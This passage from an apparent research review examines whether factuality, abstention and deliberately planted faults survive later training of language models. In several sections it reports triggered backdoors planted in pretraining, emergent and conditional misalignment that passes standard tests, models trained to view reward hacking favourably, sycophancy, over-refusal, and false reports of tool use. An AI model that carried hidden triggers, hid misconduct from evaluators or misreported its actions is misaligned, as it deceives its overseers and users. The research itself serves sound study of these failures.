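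Zhang and colleagues trained search agents, models that look for information in Wikipedia before they answer. When they trained the original model directly with a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9% of questions. Their own method first estimates the model's success rate p on each question, then sets the reward for refusing at 1 − p^γ. They call γ the "courage" factor. With their preferred value of 0.2, refusing earns 0.45 when p is 5% and 0.13 when p is 50%, so answering pays when the chance of success is above about 25%. (They also lower the reward when the model refuses more often than expected, and raise it when the model refuses less often.)

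In their best run, which began with supervised fine-tuning on examples of successful searches, right answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. Refusals rose from 1.2% to 19.2%, so wrong answers fell from about 44% to 28%. The agent avoided about seven errors for each right answer it lost. A fixed reward of 0.2 reduced errors by about as much, but right answers fell to 48.8%. Mixing in unanswerable questions, as Song and colleagues did, had unpredictable results. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent trained from scratch refused 52% of the test questions, but one that had first had supervised fine-tuning refused fewer than 2%.

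The table compares results before and after training. For the search agent, "before" means the version trained with no reward for refusing. The other models could already abstain before training.

| Model and task | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-4B, medical questions (Jha and colleagues) | 65.4% → 48.0% | 7.3% → 41.0% | 27.3% → 10.3% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, mathematics (Jha and colleagues) | 46.0% → 66.0% | 0.03% → 0% | 54.0% → 34.0% |
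| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions (Gao and colleagues) | 38.7% → 42.7% | 6.0% → 40.6% | 55.3% → 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions (Gao and colleagues) | 23.0% → 26.3% | 32.5% → 49.5% | 44.5% → 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search agent (Zhang and colleagues) | 55.2% → 52.9% | 1.2% → 19.2% | 43.6% → 27.9% |

Abstention may also affect some users more than others. Zhang and colleagues warn that models tend to know less about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages, so people who ask about these may get "not enough information" far more often.

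Supervised fine-tuning can also teach models to abstain, with mixed results. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, relabelling uncertain questions with "I don't know" reduced Llama's right answers to 24.8%. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead weights training examples by how well the model knows the facts, and reports accuracy similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Do the gains last?

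A developer who trains a model to be more factual or more willing to abstain may later fine-tune it for another purpose. None of the researchers above report doing this and then remeasuring factuality and abstention. A brief search found no other study that did so with a model trained on these rewards, though one may exist.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *SEAT*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new facts. The models' developers had already trained them to abstain on questions they couldn't answer. For example, Llama's training data ended before Kevin Farrell announced Pope Francis's death on 21 April 2025, and the model said it knew of no death he announced that day. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

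After ordinary fine-tuning on any of three collections of new facts, both models completely stopped abstaining on a set of unanswerable questions. Replay preserved some abstention, at rates of 49% to 81% as judged by people.

Shen and colleagues' own method kept the rates between 95% and 100%, and the models still learned nearly all the new facts. The models also still answered factual questions correctly, so they weren't refusing everything. The method freezes a random 80% of the parameters. It also replaces the names in the training examples with invented ones, and penalises the model for responding to these altered examples differently from the original model. This penalty resembles the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts, but it protects the model's behaviour when it has no fact to recall.

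Abstention learned through the newer rewards could be just as fragile. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary outcome reward removed all of Llama's existing abstentions. When they used only that reward in the first stage, the second stage couldn't restore abstention because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reinforce. A later round of ordinary reinforcement learning might therefore undo abstention training so thoroughly that more abstention rewards alone couldn't restore it.

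It's less clear what would happen to gains in factual accuracy. If a model has learned to state only the facts it is surest of, fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts might weaken both that habit and its knowledge of those facts. One precaution is to do the factuality training last, though this avoids the problem only until the developer next needs to update the model. Tian and colleagues applied factuality training to Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reduced its false claims from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography without reducing the number of correct ones.

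## False facts and other faults implanted on purpose

A developer who finds a false answer in a finished model usually can't tell when the model learned it or from what text. Some researchers avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves, so they know what it is and when it was introduced. They can also train a second model in the same way but without the fault. If both models then go through the same later training, the remaining difference between them shows how much of the fault survived. The method works for false facts and for harmful behavior, such as giving malicious advice.

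### Faults planted in pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% planted text. The models used OLMo's design but trained on only 100 billion tokens, about 5% of OLMo's data. The team then trained them further with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on general requests and on safe replies to harmful ones.

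The researchers planted four faults, each in separate models. Three were meant to appear only when the prompt contained a trigger, a particular string of text. Depending on the fault, the model would then reply with gibberish, repeat a prompt that might be confidential, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth fault, which needed no trigger, was a bias in 100 comparisons. Half compared products, and half were factual, such as whether a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. The planted answers to the factual comparisons were always false.

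The false comparisons remained after post-training. On questions that were not in the planted text, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave its area as 121,500 square miles, less than half the real figure. The gibberish and the leaked prompts also persisted. With the trigger, some models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, and the gibberish survived post-training even when planted text made up only 0.001% of the data.

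Compliance with harmful requests was the exception. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than the clean ones after post-training, although the trigger often made the poisoned models' replies incoherent.

Whether a fault persists may depend on whether the later training data includes the situations in which it appears. Post-training included many harmful requests with safe replies, but probably few questions about the weight of hippopotamuses. However, it also included many ordinary requests with sensible replies, and the trigger still produced gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that models with so little pretraining may have been too weak to learn to give coherent harmful replies at all. For most of the faults, they had sample outputs but no scores from before post-training, so they can't tell whether a fault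 faded or the models never learned it well.

### Leaving a false fact alone or correcting it

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested coverage more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on true statements about capitals and a larger number of false ones for 11 countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then trained some models further on geography statements that left out those countries, and others on the true capitals.

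When the later data left the countries out, the false answers became more common. The models began their answers with the planted city on 121 of 165 prompts before this training and on 146 after 2,048 more updates. The number rose in all three runs. Training on the true capitals had the opposite effect. Models trained this way gave the true capital a higher probability than the planted city in 163 of 165 comparisons, compared with 14 for the models whose later data left the countries out.

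Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B behaved similarly, though each was tested in only one run with 12 facts. After training on unrelated text, Llama still gave 11 of the 12 false capitals and Gemma gave all 12. After training on the true capitals, both models gave all 12 correctly, and the false answers didn't return after training on a further 512,000 tokens of text without these facts.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that models forget facts absent from later training, since false facts should fade as true ones do. The rest of the training data may explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues found that models forgot facts when they learned many new ones about similar names, whereas the Qwen models trained repeatedly on 120 geography statements, which probably caused little interference. Training on many new facts might well disrupt a planted falsehood, but the model could then give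 a different wrong answer.

Something like this happened with a real false claim. Facebook posts about Australia's bushfires of 2019–20 reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. The police had in fact taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over fires that they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on the posts and asked it how many people had been charged. As training went on, the answer 183 fell from 22 of 48 replies to 3, but 15 of the 22 early replies of 183 changed to 133. A developer who tracked the exact number would record most of these errors as corrected. (Models trained on neutral text also often answered 133, so the posts can't be the only source of that number.)

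The claim that people had been arrested for arson lasted better than the figure of 183 arrests. When asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, the models trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of those 15 answers included the figure 183.

### Does correction repair what depends on the fact?

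Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether models use a planted fact when nobody asks for it directly. In their game, a program has to find a country's capital among eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven true-or-false questions. Each question is about whether the capital is one of four named cities. The program follows a fixed rule, so a change in its choices must come from a change in the model's answers.

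They played the game with eight models of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters. In direct comparisons, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. But the program picked it in only 3% to 21% of games, compared with 0.3% to 7% for models trained on the true capitals. A model can therefore prefer a planted falsehood in nearly all direct comparisons but be much less affected by it in a task that uses the same fact. This fits Elhelo and colleagues' finding that knowledge often fails to carry over between formats.

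In another experiment, false statements replaced all the true ones for the chosen countries. Later training on the true capitals restored the direct answers, with models preferring the truth in at least 96% of comparisons. But the program then found the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. It found the right card in 88.4% of games with clean models given the same correction.

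Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions built on it, though the failures look like a side effect of correcting a model with this history rather than the survival of a false fact. Before correction, the program had found the right card in 81% to 94% of games with the poisoned models, so most of these decisions were sound until the correction damaged them. After correction, the program picked the planted capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the old falsehood had not come back. Instead, the models had become almost as likely to answer "true" when the correct answer was "false" as when it was "true".

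The collapse also occurred in just one small model, over three runs. When the true statements were kept in the data alongside the false ones, correction only lowered accuracy in the game from 88.8% to 82.7%. Still, a developer who checked only the direct answers would have missed the collapse.

### How firmly models hold planted facts

A model might repeat a planted fact but abandon it when challenged. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by planting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared facts learned from synthetic documents with facts placed in the model's prompt or edited into its parameters. The challenges included a four-turn debate with another model and a warning that Llama had just been trained on something false.

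Facts from the documents mostly survived these challenges, whereas facts from the prompt often did not. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, made hardly any difference. After training on the false claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, the model gave 350°F as the common advice in one response but still answered 450°F.

Planted facts that contradict basic knowledge were weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied it to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect planted falsehoods from the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B. They caught most, but missed all the falsehoods about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events.

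*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured how strongly words for falsehood register in a model's internal state. A model trained on a false fact scored 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for false facts planted in other models. The low score probably isn't due to fine-tuning making the internal state harder to read, because that should have lowered the score for the other false facts too.

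A belief that resists argument may still not survive further training, which Slocum and colleagues' main experiments didn't test. Jose and Stastny (2026) came closer in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable, and the models came to describe it favourably. Jose and Stastny then tested whether this belief would stop the models from misbehaving more widely once reinforcement learning taught them to reward hack, and found that it didn't. They conclude that such documents steer later learning predictably when they add a new association, but not when they have to override an existing one. This fits the weakness of the implausible facts, although the experiment tested how the belief affected later training, not how long the belief lasted.

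### Misconduct that seems to disappear

Harmful behavior can fade much faster than the planted capitals did. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model gave malicious or illegal advice in reply to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced these replies to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case.

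Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% after 35 steps, even though it has little to do with code or with most of the test questions. Good data from another field therefore suppressed the broad misconduct. Coverage still seemed to matter for the original fault, because the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misconduct hadn't fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

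*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also reports a strong recovery. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on broad data from a well-behaved model brought their behavior close to its original level. One suggested reason is that both models had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them. If so, the later data may have restored good behavior the models had already learned, much as known facts helped Dang and colleagues' models recall other facts they seemed to have lost.

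By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that some behaviour that models had learned to show after a trigger outlasted safety training.

Even without a deliberate trigger, misconduct can survive further training in ways that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding data. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues, in 2025 work from Anthropic, had also found context-dependent misconduct after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

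In a related experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chats. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers to the same questions in a code format. For GPT-4.1, the figures were under 2.1% and 31.2%.

These results support the coverage explanation more strongly than the pretraining study does, because the fault disappeared in ordinary conversation but remained in situations the chats didn't include. They also make GPT-4o's fast recovery harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues' main test used ordinary questions, so it could have missed misconduct that appears only with code-like prompts.

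Coverage isn't enough to remove a fault if the later data reinforces it, as the second epoch in Atmakuru and Goyal's study may have done.

### How planted faults differ from ordinary hallucinations

The training text for a planted fact usually repeats one false answer many times. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments on the smaller Qwen models, false statements made up as much as 35% of the training tokens. *Layer of Truth* (2025) points out that such misinformation, unlike random noise, keeps reinforcing the same plausible error. A model that invents a person's birthday can give a different date on each attempt, as DeepSeek-V3 did, so later training has no single false association to remove. Planted facts are probably a better model of popular misconceptions, which recur across the web, than of guesses about obscure people.

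Planted faults may also be easier to correct than errors about facts the model never learned, such as a person's birthday. With a planted fault, the model had often learned the truth beforehand and may still store it.

Training a model to contradict facts it knows can also make it misbehave. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of training a model on the same false fact. One told the model to assert the falsehood, and the other described a world in which it was true. The second led to less misconduct for 11 of 12 facts, and models misbehaved more when they still believed the truth more strongly. An ordinary guess contradicts no known truth, so it may not have these side effects.

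The experimenter also knows which facts need correcting. Tian and Rizoiu could write true statements about the 11 countries because they had chosen the false ones. A developer with an ordinary model first has to find out which of its answers are false, and later training data is least likely to cover the errors that nobody finds.

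## Hallucination rates from one training stage and one released model to the next

Most public evidence about ordinary hallucinations in large models is cruder than these experiments. It consists of scores on factual questions after different kinds of training, and error rates that developers and independent testers publish for successive releases.

### The same model after different training

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it further in two ways. DPO on pairs of better and worse answers brought gains, while more supervised fine-tuning on only the better answers from those pairs lowered the score on every task. The benefit of DPO lasted through the next stage, reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model trained without DPO did not outscore the one trained with it on any test. These scores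 measure general ability, so they don't show how many falsehoods the model stated at each stage.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) measured factual recall directly by comparing versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of short questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over the three models.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
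| None (starting model) | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

Reinforcement learning helped a lot on Natural Questions but not at all on SimpleQA, where the models knew hardly any answers to begin with. This is roughly what we would expect if reinforcement learning mostly helps a model state facts it has already stored.

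The table's rows are alternatives, not successive stages. They report accuracy, but a developer also needs to know what a model does when it can't answer correctly. After reinforcement learning, the models still failed to answer about 61% of Natural Questions correctly, and the table doesn't show whether they abstained on those questions or made up an answer. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama with an ordinary outcome reward, it also answered more questions correctly, but it stopped abstaining altogether.

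### OpenAI's figures from o1 to GPT-6

In April 2025, news outlets reported a rise in an error rate that OpenAI had measured with PersonQA, its internal set of questions about people. OpenAI reported each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate" on PersonQA in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report published with the models. Willison (2025) reproduced both numbers on his blog. If both are shares of all questions, the remainder is the share that the model did not answer.

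| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The card's description of PersonQA makes this slightly unclear, because it refers to accuracy on attempted answers. But if both numbers were shares of attempted answers, they should add up to 100%, and o1's add up to only 63%.

On this reading, o3 attempted 92% of the questions and o1 attempted 63%. The extra attempts added 12 percentage points of right answers and 17 of wrong ones. An outcome reward that gives no credit for abstaining would encourage a model to attempt more questions, but o1 and o3 differ in too many ways to attribute the change to the reward. Willison found the rise in hallucinations interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines, because as far as he could tell OpenAI had shared no further details of the test.

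The trend then turned, though not smoothly. Kalai and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models but still does so. For the next versions, OpenAI checked replies to prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, using an AI grader with web access. Aigazine gives the results: 1.1% of claims were wrong for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of replies with at least one major error went from 7.3% to 8.8% and then to 5.8%. Measured from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 nearly halved the rate of wrong claims. Measured from GPT-5, it cut the rate by about a quarter. (None of these figures is comparable with the 33% on PersonQA, which counts wrong answers to questions about people, not wrong claims in everyday chat.)

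For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used yet another test. It gave the model conversations in which users of earlier OpenAI models had flagged a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the new replies contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. The second measure comes unusually close to tracking individual errors across releases. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at settings with little reasoning. OpenAI gives the values only in a chart and warns that they're much higher than error rates in normal use.

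However, the way OpenAI built this test favours a new model. Suppose an old and a new model each make errors in 10% of conversations, and their errors are unrelated. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would fail nearly every time and the new one about 10% of the time, although neither is more accurate. The size of this effect depends on what share of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol rather than older models. OpenAI makes a similar point in the same card, saying that earlier models do badly on its jailbreak tests partly because attackers designed the prompts against them.

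Another test in the card appears, from its description, to avoid this problem. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search, but with the search tool broken, and counted how often the final message failed to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was more than ten times Astra's. This suggests that developers can use training to reduce false reports of tool use like those Yin and colleagues found after reinforcement learning.

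### One test for every developer's models

Company figures are hard to compare because each company picks its own test. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models from many developers the same questions in its AA-Omniscience test, which covers business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers 3,000 questions once in the current version, without search or other tools.

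The test produces three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100, and abstaining costs nothing. The "hallucination rate" isn't the share of all questions that the model gets wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

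In other words, it is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly.

Under this definition, a model can make fewer errors than another and still have a higher hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, reported 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 therefore answered 39 correctly and about 49 incorrectly (81% of the other 61), and left about 12 unanswered. By spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy and a net score of 20, so it answered 57 correctly and about 37 incorrectly, and left about 6 unanswered. Its hallucination rate is 37 out of 43, or 86%.

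On the same 100 questions, GPT-5.5 would give 12 fewer false answers than the other model, yet its published hallucination rate is five points higher. It answered more questions correctly, but it gave false answers to a larger share of the rest instead of declining to answer. The ranking also reverses on PersonQA, where o3 has a lower hallucination rate than o4-mini by OpenAI's measure (33% against 48%) but a higher one by Artificial Analysis' definition (80% against 75%).

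The hallucination rate can even rise when a model learns something and makes no new mistakes. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20%. If more training teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions on which it abstained, the same 10 errors are now out of 30, and the rate is 33%. The counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are a much safer guide than this rate to whether further training helped.

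The next table gives those counts for several models. The figures for wrong answers and unanswered questions were calculated from the published numbers, so they can be off by about a point.

| Model (setting) and test | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
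| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), new version of the test | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), new version of the test | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with a net score of 48. Given that score and an accuracy of at most about 66%, it gets at most about 18% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

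Press reports tend to conflate these measures. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. The published rates don't support that claim, and neither does the net score, which also counts knowledge. The article also takes the score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable, although Carbon gave a false answer to only about one question in twenty. It lost most of its points by declining to answer, which reflects a lack of knowledge and is much less dangerous to a user who reads the reply.

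GPT-6 Astra's results come from the old version of the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 44, one point above Fable 5.1. Its accuracy was at most about 65%, so it got at most about 21% of questions wrong, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. Accuracy rose by at most 8 points and errors fell by at least 16, so at least half of the fall in errors must have come from OpenAI's newer model leaving more questions unanswered or partly answered.

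Google's models changed in the same way earlier in the year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives Gemini 3 Pro a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, or about 53% right and 40% wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 with an accuracy of no more than about 56%, so it got at most about 23% wrong. Here too, most of the improvement came from the model declining to answer more often.

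### Calibration after post-training

These results are relevant to OpenAI's 2023 finding that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training. That finding covers only one model, now several generations old, and only multiple-choice questions.

AA-Omniscience tests whether the finished model declines to answer when it would have been wrong, which is closer to what a user sees. In November 2025, GPT-5 was right on about 44% of the questions it answered. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the figure is about 93%. So a model can finish post-training and still distinguish many of the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. This doesn't show that Carbon's probabilities are calibrated, and it may well have declined some questions it could have answered. But the loss of calibration in GPT-4 looks more like a result of how OpenAI trained it at the time than an unavoidable effect of post-training.

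### How far the rankings can be trusted

With 3,000 questions and one run, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points for an accuracy of 68% and about 3 for Fable 5.1's net score. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is therefore too small to mean much, but Carbon's lead over both is probably real.

A developer could also raise its score by training on the published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and for 86 models tested when the new version launched, the average difference between scores on public and private questions was only 0.2 points. Such training therefore doesn't seem to be a serious problem yet.

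Changes to the test matter more. For the new version, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Astra's 44 and Opus 5.5's 48 therefore shouldn't be ranked together. Astra was narrowly ahead of Fable 5.1 on the old version, but on the new one Fable 5.1 is in the top three and Astra isn't.

The same model also gets very different shares of questions right depending on how obscure they are. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA. Anthropic also used ECLeKTic, a test of facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, and extended it to 12 languages. On that test the model answered 12.1% of questions wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about a third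 correct.

### Errors that newer releases have dropped

Some kinds of hallucination have nearly disappeared from recent models. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, first reported by *Nature*, of 50 odd or undesirable traits that papers had documented in language models between late 2022 and late 2025. Researchers gave the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 onwards. Newer models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist, and nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared. On average, a trait lasted about 16 months after a paper documented it.

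The result for references is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that developers might be able to fix this kind of error. The analysis gives no reason to think newer models have also stopped guessing strangers' birthdays.

These results call for some caution because the traits became known when someone found them striking in a particular model, so some would probably look weaker in any other model. Developers also read these papers and may have trained against the published examples. The analysis appeared as a blog post without peer review. Three traits had grown stronger, including the tendency to approve of whatever the user prefers. The number of invented references in circulation can also rise even if newer models produce fewer. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, pointed out that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023,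 probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

### Why a new release isn't a later checkpoint

A drop in hallucinations from one release to the next may have little to do with further training, because successive models can also differ in other ways, such as size. When Grok 4 led the accuracy ranking in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that its size might be the reason, since Elon Musk had said it had 3 trillion parameters.

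Size is also the usual explanation for the opposite result. In *Bigger models are not the way*, the blogger arrowtsx (2026) argues that training on large volumes of factual text teaches a model to always have an answer. The evidence is that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, had 28%. But these models come from different companies, which presumably used different data and rewards. The pattern also has exceptions. Jackson and colleagues list Llama 3.1 405B among the models with low hallucination rates. They describe gpt-oss-120b, which is less than a third of that size, as less reliable than Claude 4.5 Haiku at similar accuracy.

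The training text also changes. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. A model with a later cutoff can answer some questions that its predecessor couldn't because the answers didn't exist when the predecessor finished training.

A leaderboard score may reflect more than one model. Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 with an older model, Opus 4.8, as a fallback that could answer when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request. Some of the answers behind Fable 5's score may therefore have come from Opus 4.8.

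Newer models don't always hallucinate less. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy among the models tested in June 2026 but only 15th for avoiding hallucination. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5, released in July, as more prone to hallucinate than Fable 5, though the difference was small. Fable 5 got 65% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and about 22% wrong, while Opus 5 got 61% right and about 24% wrong. Each model gave wrong answers to a little over 60% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Opus 5 seems to have had slightly less knowledge and guessed about as readily. It was also a separate, cheaper model, so the difference doesn't show that training made Fable 5 worse.

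Developers also choose which results to publish and how much detail to give. Anthropic calls hallucination "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. The scores that TecAdmin quotes for Fable 5.2 cover coding, computer use, office automation and a hard general exam that the model took with tools. None of these tests separately measures false statements the model makes from memory. A company that changes its factuality test with each generation, as OpenAI has done, can report an improvement every time without giving outsiders results they can compare across generations.

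Two versions of the model in free ChatGPT are the closest thing to two checkpoints of a released model. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna there on 7 October 2026 and replaced it on 29 October with a version that gives shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version had higher factual error rates than the first on all six of OpenAI's measures. The new version still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August.

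An update like this, released three weeks later under the same name, probably comes from further training of the same model, though OpenAI could also have changed other things, such as the model's standing instructions. Reply length probably doesn't explain the higher error rates, because replies on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, became about 12% shorter, which should leave less room for false claims. The HealthBench score, which OpenAI adjusts for length, still fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions. OpenAI shows the factual error rates only in a chart, so the exact figures aren't public. But the direction matches the controlled experiments, in which training a model for some other purpose often made it less accurate. Anyone who compared only the August model with the one from 29 October would have seen an improvement and missed the decline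 in between.
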